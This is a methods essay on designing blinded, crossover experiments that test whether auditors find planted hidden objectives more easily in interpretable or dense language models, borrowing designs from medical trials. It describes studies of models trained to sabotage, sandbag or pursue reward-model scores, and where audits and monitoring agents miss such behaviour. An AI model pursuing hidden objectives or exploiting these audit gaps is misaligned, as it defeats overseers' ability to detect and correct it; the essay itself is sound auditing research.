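*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study, though it concerns a different task. The team gave 25 people the full records of AI safety research projects and asked how likely the researcher was to have deliberately distorted the result. Twelve of the 22 records were sabotaged. The team assigned records at random but never gave anyone two records of the same experiment. Each person completed between one and ten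 audits, for a total of 104, with up to 90 minutes of active work on each.

The team scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for sabotaged, 0 for honest). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, average scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.388. Part of this spread was luck, because some people drew harder records. When Shenoy and colleagues subtracted each record's average score, the range of the middle half of these auditors' scores shrank by about a quarter, from 0.120 to 0.092. They warn that the highest and lowest averages are not reliable estimates of skill, because each person completed so few audits.

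Fifteen auditors described their experience in machine learning and AI safety, and their answers showed no clear relationship with their scores, though some categories contained only one or two people. Scores also didn't improve with practice, even though auditors learned the correct answer after every audit. The sample is too small to conclude that experience and practice don't help.

The task is very different from auditing a model's weights. These auditors read reports, code and logs, which requires knowledge of experimental method, and they never had to interpret a neuron or an SAE feature. They also knew what kind of problem to look for and that about half the records contained it. The study is a reason to expect large differences between auditors, but the organisers can't use its figures to predict their size in their own experiment.

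*Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* describes a study in which 16 readers diagnosed tissue samples both under a microscope and from digital slides. Overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between methods, and each reader's own gap between methods was typically smaller than the gaps between readers at the same site. If architecture has a similarly small effect compared with auditor skill, the results of an experiment that gives different models to different teams will mostly reflect differences between the teams.

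### Two designs from medicine

Surgeons usually specialise in one way of treating a problem, so a trial that asks every surgeon to perform two operations may compare a practised operation with an unpractised one. Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, call this differential expertise bias. They surveyed surgeons in a trial that compared nailing a broken shin bone with and without reaming, which means first widening the canal inside the bone. In the year before joining, the median surgeon had performed 12 operations with reaming and 2 without. Surgeons also tended to return to what they knew. They reamed the bone in 40 of the 498 patients assigned to no reaming, but skipped reaming in only 5 of the 510 assigned to it. An auditor might similarly give up on an unfamiliar concept viewer and go back to chatting with the model.

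Devereaux and colleagues recommend expertise-based trials, which randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who is expert in one of the two operations and performs only that one. In the audit, SAE specialists would examine the dense model, and specialists in the readable design would examine the interpretable one.

Using specialists for each method removes the bias from unfamiliarity, but it assumes that both methods have experts and that the two groups are equally able. Devereaux and colleagues focus on established operations because surgeons have not yet developed expertise in new ones. Differences in general skill can also bias the comparison, because chance decides which patients go to which surgeons but not which surgeons specialise in which operation. If more talented researchers have gone into SAEs, the dense model will get better auditors as well as more experienced ones. For Steerling-8B,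 the model with a concept module, most of the experts probably work for its developer, Guide Labs, which has an interest in the result. The design would suit a comparison of packages once independent specialists exist for both models.

Radiologists more often control for general skill by having the same people use both methods. In the usual multi-reader study, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains, the same radiologists interpret scans of the same patients with each test. They see the scans in random order, often with at least a month between two readings of the same case so that they don't remember the first. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives a standard model for the results:

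θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

Here θ̂_ij is the measured performance of reader j with test i, μ is a constant, and τ_i is the effect of the test. R_j is the reader's general skill, and (τR)_ij is how much better or worse the reader does with test i than that skill would suggest. The last term is random error. In an audit, the tests would be the two architectures, so R_j would be general auditing skill and (τR)_ij would be architecture-specific skill.

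Subtracting a reader's score on one test from their score on the other removes R_j but not the architecture-specific term. If some readers are better with one test and others with the other, these differences tend to average out over many readers. If nearly all readers know one test better, their shared advantage becomes part of τ_i, and no analysis of these scores can separate it from a real difference between the tests. The multi-reader design controls for general skill but assumes that readers are equally familiar with both tests.

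*Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* had the same four readers interpret mammograms with and without the contrast images, but had a separate group of four read the MRI scans. The comparison with MRI therefore depends partly on how good each group's readers were. With four readers per group, one exceptional reader can noticeably change the average.

Auditors can't copy the usual radiology design exactly, because they won't forget an objective as a radiologist may forget one scan among hundreds.

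### A crossover with two objectives

The organisers can compare each team's results on the two kinds of model by planting two objectives, A and B. Each team then audits one dense model and one interpretable model, with a different objective in each. Some teams start with the dense model and others with the interpretable one, which makes this a crossover design.

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* describes a similar arrangement for detecting prostate cancer. Sixteen readers each received 15 cases from group A and 15 from group B. In the first session, they read group A with the software's help and group B without it. Four weeks later they swapped, so each reader saw all 30 cases both ways. The first session alone would not have been enough, because group A might have contained easier cases. An audit can't include the swap, so other teams have to audit the opposite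 combinations instead.

This requires four models, because the builders have to plant each objective in each architecture. Objectives A and B may differ in difficulty, but each should be equally strong in both architectures. Equal numbers of teams then follow each of four sequences.

The table gives hypothetical success rates in brackets. In this example, the interpretable architecture adds a = 20 percentage points, objective B is b = 10 points easier to find than objective A, and working in the second round adds r = 15 points.

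| Sequence | First round | Second round | Interpretable minus dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dense with A (30%) | Interpretable with B (75%) | a + b + r = 45 |
| 2 | Dense with B (40%) | Interpretable with A (65%) | a − b + r = 25 |
| 3 | Interpretable with A (50%) | Dense with B (55%) | a − b − r = −5 |
| 4 | Interpretable with B (60%) | Dense with A (45%) | a + b − r = 15 |

The organisers first subtract each team's dense result from its interpretable result. A team with more general skill does better on both models, so its skill cancels. They then average the four differences:

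(45 + 25 − 5 + 15) / 4 = 20

This recovers the effect of architecture, because b and r each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The same four differences also give the other two effects. Adding the differences for sequences 1 and 4, subtracting those for sequences 2 and 3, and dividing by four gives the 10 points for the easier objective. Adding the differences for sequences 1 and 2, subtracting those for sequences 3 and 4, and dividing by four gives the 15 points for the second round.

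To measure the difference in uplift, the organisers need other teams to follow the same four sequences without white-box tools.

The crossover does not remove a bias that all the teams share. If every team finds the interpretable model harder because its design is new to them, the value of *a* falls in all four rows, and so does the average.

### Learning between rounds

The calculation assumes that a first audit helps the second equally whichever model comes first, which may be false. An auditor who starts with the interpretable model's clear list of named concepts might learn what a planted objective tends to look like and then recognise one in the dense model's SAE output. An auditor who starts with the dense model and finds it confusing might learn much less.

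Suppose that starting with the interpretable model adds 25 points to the second audit, while starting with the dense model adds only 5. The four differences become 35, 15, −15 and 5, which average 10. This is half the interpretable model's real lead of 20 points, because auditing it first raises the scores of the later dense audits.

Statisticians call this a carryover effect. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, analyse experiments in which some participants receive condition A and then B and the rest receive B and then A. They prove that if carryover is possible, only the comparison between groups in the first period gives an unbiased estimate. The four sequences above have the same weakness because each team audits both architectures. Averaging the first round in the example gives 55% for the interpretable model and 35% for the dense one, which is the correct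 difference of 20 points. But this comparison is between different teams, so differences in their general skill no longer cancel, and it leaves out half the audits.

Jiang and Ding also show that the carryover can be estimated if some participants receive the same condition twice. In the audit, some teams would examine two dense models and others two interpretable ones, again with a different objective each time. This raises the number of sequences from four to eight, which may be too many for human teams. With fewer teams, the organisers should report both the first-round comparison and the full crossover, and decide in advance which is the main result so that they can't choose the one they prefer afterwards.

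In drug trials, researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, explain that this is often impossible in their field because people can't unlearn a tool. They reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% included carryover in the analysis, although every paper in the review cited guidelines recommending it.

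A practice session can reduce how much auditors learn between scored rounds. In *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025), participants began with an unrecorded task so they would not have to learn the software during the recorded ones. Auditors should practise on one model of each architecture, with objectives unrelated to A or B. The organisers should withhold the answers until every team has finished both rounds. Shenoy and colleagues revealed the truth after each audit, which gave auditors a chance to learn a particular researcher's habits.

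### Leaks between teams

Jiang and Ding also assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's results. A leaked answer would violate this assumption. After the first round, teams on sequences 1 and 3 may know objective A, which teams on sequences 2 and 4 are about to look for. Teams on sequences 2 and 4 may likewise know objective B, which the other teams are about to look for.

If leaks made every second-round audit succeed, the differences in the example would be 70, 60, −50 and −40, which average 10. The leaks would help audits of both architectures, but they would halve the measured effect because the architectures would no longer differ in the second round. A leak that reached only some teams could bias the result in either direction.

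One safeguard is to have all teams audit the same objective at the same time. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) used this design with two groups. Both worked on the same task in the first period, one in noise and the other in normal conditions, and then swapped conditions for a different task. If the audit kept only sequences 1 and 3, every team would look for A in the first round and B in the second, so a leak between rounds would not help any team. The two differences from these sequences, 45 and −5, still average 20.

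With only two sequences, the organisers could no longer tell whether the second round went better because objective B was easier or because the teams had learned something. The first-round comparison, which carryover can't bias, would also depend on objective A alone. The four-sequence version is better if the organisers can keep the teams apart, for example by recruiting them from different organisations and running each round at the same time for everyone. The two-sequence version may be safer if the teams all come from one office or a small research community.

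### Training to a set standard

Requiring each auditor to complete a few practice audits of each architecture may not equalise their architecture-specific skill. Devereaux and colleagues explain why a similar rule doesn't work in surgery. Surgeons can keep improving long after they reach the minimum number of operations, so those who started with more experience stay ahead. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study of 5,678 heart operations in which death rates fell steadily over surgeons' first four years of independent practice. Also, if one operation is harder to learn than another, surgeons will be less competent at it after the same number of practice cases.

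A standard based on results has a different flaw. Suppose the organisers train everyone until they find the planted objective in four of five practice models of each architecture. If the dense model is harder to audit, people will need more training to reach that standard, and the extra training could remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

A better test would be whether auditors can use the tools when they already know what to look for. Exercises could include finding the feature or concept for a named topic, explaining which entries contributed most to a word, and noticing when a label doesn't match the texts that activate it. Both groups should reach the same accuracy on these exercises. The organisers can then give further practice on full audits until each person's results stop improving, and record how many hours that took for each architecture. Results don't need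 to level off at the same point for both architectures. This follows a suggestion by Devereaux and colleagues to choose surgeons who can document that they have reached the plateau of the learning curve.

Few projects could train people for that long, so the organisers should also record how much experience each auditor has with SAEs, dense models and the interpretable design. These records show who the result applies to, but the organisers can't use them to correct the result for unfamiliarity if hardly anyone has experience with the new design. A stronger test is to give a random half of the auditors twice as much training on the interpretable model. If they do much better on it than the other half, unfamiliarity was probably still making the audits of that model less successful.

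### AI auditors

AI auditors avoid several of these problems. An AI model can start each audit with the same instructions and no memory of earlier ones, so the organisers can use the same objective in both architectures and repeat an audit as often as they like, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with AuditBench's agent. The auditor's general skill is then the same for both models, and the order of the audits doesn't need balancing. The organisers only have to ensure that no run has access to notes from an earlier one.

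However, many runs of one AI model are not the same as many auditors. Obuchowski, in *Multireader, multicase receiver operating characteristic analysis*, stresses the distinction between treating readers as fixed and treating them as a random sample, because it determines how far the results generalise. A thousand runs of one agent would measure that agent's performance very precisely but show very little about other auditors. The choice of agent can matter a great deal. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, nine AI models also audited the research records, and their average scores for identifying the most serious planted flaws ranged from 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The human average was 25.2%.

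The organisers should therefore use several AI auditors from different developers and report their results separately. They shouldn't assume that AI auditors would rank the two architectures as human teams would. The comparison in Shenoy and colleagues' study also doesn't settle whether AI auditors are better than people, because the conditions differed. The people could run experiments and learn from feedback, while the AI auditors could do neither. The people could also consult AI models, but some of the AI auditors were newer than any model the people could use.

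Identical copies of an AI auditor can still be biased. AI models learn from published text, which contains far more about SAEs than about concept modules or weight-sparse transformers. An AI auditor may therefore have the same bias as a human trained on dense models. Every copy would share that bias, so more runs would reduce the noise in the estimate but not the bias.

The organisers could test for this bias in several ways, though no published trial seems to have used any of them on these architectures. One is to show the auditor the same list of active features in two sets of runs, labelled as SAE output in one and as concept module output in the other. Because the lists are identical, a consistent difference in success would come from what the auditor associates with each label. This test would detect a prejudice about the label, but not a lack of skill at something an SAE doesn't offer,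 such as tracing connections between neurons.

Another test is to write a guide to each architecture, with the same length and number of worked examples, and to run the audits with and without the guides. If the guide to the interpretable model helps much more than the guide to the dense one, unfamiliarity was probably part of the reason auditors did worse on the interpretable model. The organisers could then lengthen both guides until doing so stops helping. If the gap in success between the two models is still narrowing when they run out of material, they should report success at each guide length, because any single figure would depend on how much instruction the auditors received.

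The organisers could also compare AI auditors trained before and after the new architecture was published. This is weaker evidence because newer models are usually also more capable. Across the nine AI auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study, general capability correlated at 0.84 with the score for identifying planted flaws. The organisers would have to check whether the gap between the two architectures differed between older and newer auditors, and even a difference could reflect capability if better auditors benefit more from one architecture.

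This bias would also affect human teams. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors described their tools for 93 audits and mentioned using AI agents in 87 of them. The organisers should therefore give every human team the same AI assistant and test that assistant for the bias too.

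## Blinding the auditors and testing whether it held

An auditor's prejudice about an architecture can affect an audit only if the auditor knows, or thinks they know, which architecture they are auditing. Hiding the architecture would remove that bias, but doing so is difficult, and the usual methods make the readable model less readable. The organisers have to decide how much to hide and then check whether they succeeded.

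### What to hide, and from whom

The auditors, the tool operators and the graders can all bias the result. The operators keep the models and software running, and the graders decide whether a report names the planted objective.

| | Auditors | Tool operators | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the objective is | Hide | Hide | Reveal, because they need the answer |
| Whether this model has one | Hide | Hide | Hide |
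| Which architecture it has | Hide if possible | Impossible to hide | Hide |
| That the experiment compares architectures | Hide until the end | Usually impossible to hide | Hide |

Operators will know which model is which because they have to repair two different pieces of software. An operator could easily reveal this to an auditor by saying "the concept server is down again". To prevent this, auditors should send their requests on a written form and receive standard replies. Keeping operators unaware of the planted objective also prevents them from hinting at it.

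Graders can work without knowing the architecture if the reports don't reveal it. A report that says "neuron 4,012 fires on chocolate" does reveal it, so the auditors should write their conclusion separately, describing the suspected objective in plain language without naming any tool. The grader can compare every conclusion with the same list of planted objectives, even when the model has none, and so doesn't need to know which models have one.

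The organisers can honestly tell auditors that each model may or may not have a hidden objective and that they will explain the rest afterwards. But auditors need practice on both architectures, and the practice will reveal that there are two architectures unless the practice models also look alike.

### What gives the architecture away

| Clue | What an auditor could notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
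| Tensor shapes (the dimensions of the weight matrices) | A matrix with more than 33,000 rows looks like a library of concepts | Keep the weights on a server that accepts only a fixed list of requests |
| Zero weights | In the sparsest models, 999 weights in every 1,000 are zero | The same |
| Generation by diffusion | Text arrives in blocks, and the model can fill in blanks | Show only finished replies and switch off blank-filling, or use an autoregressive pair |
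| Speed | One model answers faster | Hold every reply for the same fixed time |
| Identity | A chat model may name its developer when asked | Train both models to give the same invented name |
| Writing style | One model makes more mistakes or repeats itself | Match the models' abilities and train both on the same conversations |
| Native features | The names are unusually tidy, or the same number of features is always active | Show both models through a common interface |

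Writing style is the hardest of these to deal with, because auditors have to be able to talk to the model. If the organisers compared Steerling-8B with LLaDA 8B, which scores far higher on the same benchmarks, auditors could probably tell them apart with a few difficult questions. Two models that differ only in the concept module and have about the same loss would be much harder to distinguish. The choice of models therefore partly determines whether blinding is possible.

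A model's features can be just as revealing of its identity. In the Sparse Transformer, exactly eight neurons can fire in each layer at any position, so an auditor who has read about the model could identify it by counting the active neurons. Steerling can also trace its output to passages in its training data, as Madsen and colleagues explain. The organisers would have to remove this function or build an equivalent for the dense model. Removing it is safer because the function might lead an auditor straight to the planted examples.

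### A common interface

A shared feature browser helps match the tools used on the two models, and it can also hide the models' native features from auditors. It should number the features and, for each one, show example texts that activate it, its strength at each word of the current conversation, and a control that turns it up, down or off.

The control can work identically for SAE features, neurons and concepts, because each adds its own vector to an activation. If feature i has strength a_i and vector d_i, the interface changes the activation h to

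h′ = h + (s − 1) · a_i · d_i

where s is the setting that the auditor chooses. Setting s to 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the feature off and 2 doubles it. To switch on an inactive feature, the interface can add d_i at that feature's typical strength. In a TopK model, the change has to come after the model has selected its eight neurons, or another neuron would take the place of the one that the auditor switched off.

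This formula changes only the one feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Some SAE tools instead replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction before editing it, which discards everything the SAE missed. With such a tool, the dense model would get slightly worse whenever an auditor used a control and the interpretable model would not, which would give auditors a clue about which model they were auditing.

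The organisers also have to standardise the display:

- Number the features at random, so that named and unnamed concepts don't fall into separate ranges.
- Give each strength as a percentile of that feature's own values on a shared set of texts, because raw strengths have different scales in the two models.
- Show the same number of features at every word, and leave out dead ones.
- Replace the developer's concept names with labels written in the same way as the dense model's.
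- Mark whole words instead of tokens if the models divide text differently.
- Use the same file names and error messages, since an AI auditor is likely to read them.

### A blinded comparison from 2022

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is an early precedent for hiding the architecture from auditors behind a shared display. The researchers tried to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. Their function multiplies the inputs x of a layer's neurons by softmax(x), so large values suppress small ones. This shrinks concepts spread thinly over many neurons and preserves those that have their own neuron. They also added a normalisation step, because without it the models performed like standard ones 30 to 50% smaller.

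The team took 60 neurons from each new model and 60 from its standard counterpart, at five sizes from 1 to 64 layers. Raters saw these 600 neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, with the words that activated it highlighted in shades of red. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The three raters had all co-written the paper and so had an interest in the result, and the blinding was meant to keep that from affecting their judgements.

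In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the standard model to about 60% in the new one. At 64 layers, it was 33% in the standard model and 42% in the new one. With 60 neurons rated from each, that gap is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The team also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation step but kept the standard activation function. It scored about halfway between the other two, so the new activation function may account for only part of the improvement.

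The architecture was fairly easy to hide here, because the models were nearly identical and the raters saw only coloured text. But Elhage and colleagues don't report asking the raters to guess which model each neuron came from. The new function shrinks small activations, which could leave fewer faint highlights in the text and may have given the raters a clue. One rater found a much larger improvement than the others, from about 20% to 60% instead of 40% to 60%. After unblinding, the team had the impression that this rater had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore faint activations. That is plausible, but a rater who had learned to recognise standard neurons by their faint highlights could have produced the same pattern. Recording a guess for each neuron would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

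Blinding could not fix a more serious flaw in the display, which was that it showed raters only the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active. They also found signs that the new models kept some features in small activations, which raters would never see. A common interface for auditors should therefore draw its example texts from the whole range of activation strengths, especially if one of the architectures was designed to make the strongest activations look easy to interpret.

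### What a common interface discards

A common interface, like any matched toolkit, can leave out what is distinctive about the interpretable model. How much of the model's advantage this removes depends on the design.

A concept-module model loses relatively little under blinding. The interface can still show how much each concept contributes to a word's score, and it can do the same for the dense model using an SAE on the final hidden state. It should probably hide the remainder, the part of the score that no feature accounts for, because its size might reveal the architecture. The concept model does lose its original labels, which may be better or worse than the new ones.

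A weight-sparse model loses much more from blinding. An auditor of such a model can follow a circuit connection by connection and know that nothing is missing. The interface could list the 20 strongest connections of every feature in both models, but those might be all the connections in the sparse model and only a tiny fraction in the dense one. Telling auditors whether the list is complete would reveal the architecture, but without that information the auditor of the sparse model can't know that nothing is missing, and that knowledge is what makes the circuit useful.

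These losses fall mostly on the interpretable model, so if auditors still find the objective more often in that model through the common interface, that is strong evidence for the architecture. If they don't, the architecture may still help people who can use all of it.

### Full masking, partial masking, or both

With full masking, the auditors use the common interface and know neither the objective nor the architecture. If the blinding works, their beliefs about the two designs can't explain a difference in success, but the result applies only to what auditors can find through that interface.

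Masking the objective but not the model's type lets auditors use each model's own tools, including circuits and original concept names. This suits a comparison of each model together with its tools, because a buyer's auditors will also know which type they are auditing. The study auditors' expectations then affect the result, although equal time limits prevent them from working longer on the model they favor.

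The organisers could run the masked and unmasked audits as separate arms and assign auditors to them at random. Suppose the interpretable model leads by 10 percentage points with full masking and by 30 when auditors know the architecture and use its own tools. The extra 20 points could come from better tools or from auditors' greater confidence. The organisers could separate these explanations by adding a third arm, in which auditors use the common interface but are told which architecture they have.

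| Arm | Interface | Auditors know the architecture | Interpretable model's lead (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Common | No | 10 points |
| Told, common interface | Common | Yes | 18 points |
| Told, native tools | Each model's own | Yes | 30 points |

In this example, knowing the architecture adds 8 points and the native tools add another 12. If the auditors who were told the architecture and the masked auditors had done equally well, the organisers would not need to worry about whether the blind held.

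Three arms need three times as many auditors, which is feasible with AI auditors but rarely with people. If there are only enough human teams for one arm, it is usually better to mask only the objective. Full masking would take away the tools that benefit most from human expertise, and experienced auditors might well identify the architecture anyway. The AI auditors can then provide an estimate of how much knowing the architecture matters, though that knowledge might affect people differently.

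### Models with nothing to find

To hide from auditors whether a model has a planted objective, the study must include some clean models, which have none. If every model has one, auditors will soon assume so and keep searching until they have something to report. Clean models also let researchers count false alarms.

Jordan and Joseph, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describe a game of this kind about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The red team built five models, some sandbagging and the others benign decoys, and a blinded blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The red team could give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages, so odd behaviour alone was not evidence of sandbagging.

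Anthropic ran a similar game in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. These saboteurs were "overt" because the team did not train them to evade an audit. The game also included two benign models, the original internal model and a version with additional training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

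An automated agent first generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor, one of the authors, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, assigning each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each benign model a probability below 50%. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs and picked three at random would have a 1 in 10 chance.

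On its own, the agent clearly exposed only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The game blinded the auditor only to which models engaged in sabotage. He knew that he was looking for sabotage, and all five models had the same architecture, so there was no difference in design to hide from him. The game is good evidence that an audit can distinguish models that engage in sabotage from those that don't when the saboteurs make little effort to hide it, but it provides little evidence about objectives that models have learned to conceal.

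Its most useful lesson for an experiment with two architectures is that a clean model should have as much extra training as the planted one, as the builders' control trained on ordinary text already does. Otherwise auditors may simply learn to recognise a fine-tuned model. Both benign models in the study behaved noticeably worse than Anthropic's released Claude models, and one gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones, anyone could have picked out the saboteurs from the agent's scores.

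Each architecture needs its own clean model, and the organisers shouldn't tell the auditors how many models are clean. If auditors know that exactly half are clean, classifying some models gives them information about the rest.

### Asking the auditors to guess

The simplest test of a blind is to ask the people behind it what they think they have. Medical researchers often do this with patients, who may guess that they received the drug or the placebo, or say that they don't know. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index that turns the answers from each group into one number:

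index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / number of people asked

The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. In one example, a trial of a cholesterol drug, 82 of the patients who received the drug guessed right, 25 guessed wrong and 170 were unsure, which gives (82 − 25)/277, or 0.21. The index for the placebo group was 0.01. As a rule of thumb, the software documentation *Blinding Assessment Indexes for Randomized, Controlled, Clinical Trials* (Schwartz and Mercaldo, 2022) treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding.

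Suppose that 12 auditors examine the interpretable model, and 9 guess its architecture correctly, 1 guesses wrong and 2 are unsure. The index is (9 − 1)/12 = 0.67, far above 0.2. Landsman, Fillery and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size calculations for blinding assessment*, give a formula for the 95% confidence interval, which simplifies to

index ± 1.96 · √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

where p is the share of right guesses, q the share of wrong ones and n the number of people asked. Here the interval runs from about 0.31 to 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By the usual rule, the blind has failed for this group.

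The organisers should also look at the guesses about the dense model before concluding that the auditors recognised the interpretable one. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real. Nearly everyone guessed the same treatment, so a patient's guess was weak evidence of which treatment they had received.

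*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups' guesses directly. Applied to the audit, the index is the share of the interpretable model's auditors who guess "interpretable" minus the share of the dense model's auditors who do. When some people are unsure, the index counts half of them towards each answer.

| Guesses about the dense model (12 auditors) | Bang index, interpretable model | Bang index, dense model | Difference between groups |
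|---|---|---|---|
| 9 "dense", 1 "interpretable", 2 unsure | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9 "interpretable", 1 "dense", 2 unsure | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, the auditors can tell the models apart, so the blind has clearly failed. In the second, they assume that any model behind an unusual interface is interpretable. Their guesses don't depend on which model they have, so this shared belief is less likely to favour either model.

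How often people answer "don't know" depends on how they are asked. Petroff and colleagues report that 29% of patients in a heart trial chose it at one hospital and 72% at another, and they recommend not offering it. For an audit, it would be better to require a guess and then ask auditors how confident they are and why. Their reasons can reveal a leak, such as a difference in speed between the models, that the organisers could close before the next round.

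A small experiment can reveal a failed blind but can rarely show that the blind held. If none of 12 auditors is unsure and their index is exactly 0, its 95% interval still runs from −0.57 to 0.57. By Landsman and colleagues' formula, narrowing the interval to ±0.2 takes about 96 people per model. In a trial comparing initial interpretations by AI and by sonographers, cardiologists made nearly 3,500 guesses, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate indices of 0.07 and 0.09, with intervals extending only a few hundredths to each side. An audit could collect that many guesses from AI auditors, but the guesses would show only whether those AI auditors recognised the architecture.

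### When to ask

The timing of the question matters because auditors can use their success or failure to guess which model they had. Suppose the blind is perfect, and auditors find the objective in 70% of audits of the interpretable model and 40% of audits of the dense one. Afterwards, everyone who succeeded guesses "interpretable", since they expect such a model to be easier, and everyone who failed guesses "dense". For the interpretable model, 70% of guesses are right and 30% are wrong, giving an index of 0.4. For the dense model, 60% are right and 40% are wrong, giving 0.2. The blind would appear to have failed, even though the auditors based their guesses only on their results.

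Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients after any leak has had time to occur but before they can feel the treatment working. For human auditors, that would mean asking after about an hour with the model but before they have a serious lead. However, auditors would learn from the question that the experiment involves different architectures. In a crossover, where each team audits both models, the question could also prompt them to look for differences in the second round.

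A separate group who take no part in the real audits could avoid both problems. They would use the common interface on clean models of both architectures and then guess which architecture each model has. Clean models have no planted objective, so success at finding one can't influence the guesses. The test is also easy to repeat whenever the organisers improve the interface. The real auditors can then guess at the end of their last audit, after they have submitted their reports but before they learn the results.

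With AI auditors, the organisers can copy the record of an audit at any point and ask an auditor running from that copy to guess which architecture it is auditing. The original auditor continues without seeing the question. Repeating this at several stages would show whether the auditor recognises the architecture from the start or only after finding the objective.

Late guesses still have some use if the organisers analyse successful and unsuccessful audits separately. In the example above, everyone who succeeded guessed "interpretable", whichever model they had, so guesses within that group don't differ between the models. If guesses do differ between the models among auditors with the same outcome, that suggests a leak. But the difference could also come from how easy the successful audits felt, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in early guesses.

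If the blind failed, the organisers shouldn't remove the auditors who guessed right. Succeeding at the audit may have helped some of them guess, so removing them would distort the success rates. Landsman and colleagues describe a test of whether a treatment's measured effect depends on what participants guessed, but it requires good estimates from earlier data, which nobody has for audits like these. Comparing masked auditors with auditors who were told the architecture is more reliable, because the organisers choose at random whom to tell.

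## Scoring the audits and deciding how many are needed

The organisers should write the rule for deciding which reports are right before the first audit. If they write it after reading the reports, they can adjust it until the architecture they prefer wins. They also need to fix the number of audits in advance, because a comparison with a handful of teams can rarely distinguish two models, however carefully the graders score it.

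### What counts as finding the objective

Suppose the planted objective is to get high scores from reward models. A report could contain any of the following:

- The objective itself: the model gives answers that reward models score highly, even when users would not want them.
- Only its symptoms: the model adds chocolate to recipes and rarely sends people to a doctor.
- Internal evidence: a particular feature becomes active where the model exploits a bias, and switching it off weakens the habit.

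Counting symptoms as success can reverse the result. For example, auditors of the interpretable model might name the objective in 30% of audits and only its symptoms in another 50%, while auditors of the dense model name the objective in 45% and only its symptoms in 15%. The dense model is then easier to audit if only naming the objective counts (45% against 30%), but the interpretable model is easier if symptoms count too (80% against 60%). This could easily happen with a concept module, which may show "chocolate" clearly without showing the reason for it. Since the experiment is about hidden objectives, the main result should count only audits that name the objective, with symptom-only audits reported alongside.

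Auditors should not need internal evidence to succeed. Those without white-box tools can't provide any, so their success rate would be zero by definition and the uplift would be meaningless. Internal evidence should still be recorded, because an auditor may name the right objective after a lucky conversation without ever using the model's internals. A separate grader should check this evidence, since it would reveal the architecture to the main graders. The separate grader can switch off the cited feature and measure whether the expression rate falls.

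The score also depends on how many guesses the auditor gets. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if one of its ten predictions was correct, so an auditor who had found nothing had several chances to succeed by luck. It is better to score one main conclusion and record the alternatives separately.

Auditors may also find a real problem that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the base model's existing oddities, and they acknowledge that this complicates the win criteria. The organisers can list both clean models' oddities beforehand and keep a separate category for true but unplanted findings.

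### Verdicts, grades and times

A yes/no verdict is easy to explain and analyse, but it discards information. Shenoy and colleagues, whose auditors looked for deliberate flaws in research projects, used three grades instead. An auditor fully identified a flaw if their proposed fix would have resolved it, and partially identified it if the diagnosis was incomplete. Across 155 opportunities, auditors fully identified 17% of the flaws, partially identified 9% and missed 74%. Szablewski and colleagues used a finer scale, with a language model rating each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the true quirk.

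Graded scoring can reveal smaller differences, but an average score is hard to interpret. If finding a symptom earns half credit, two auditors who each find a symptom count as much as one who finds the objective. Few people responsible for a model's safety would consider those results equivalent.

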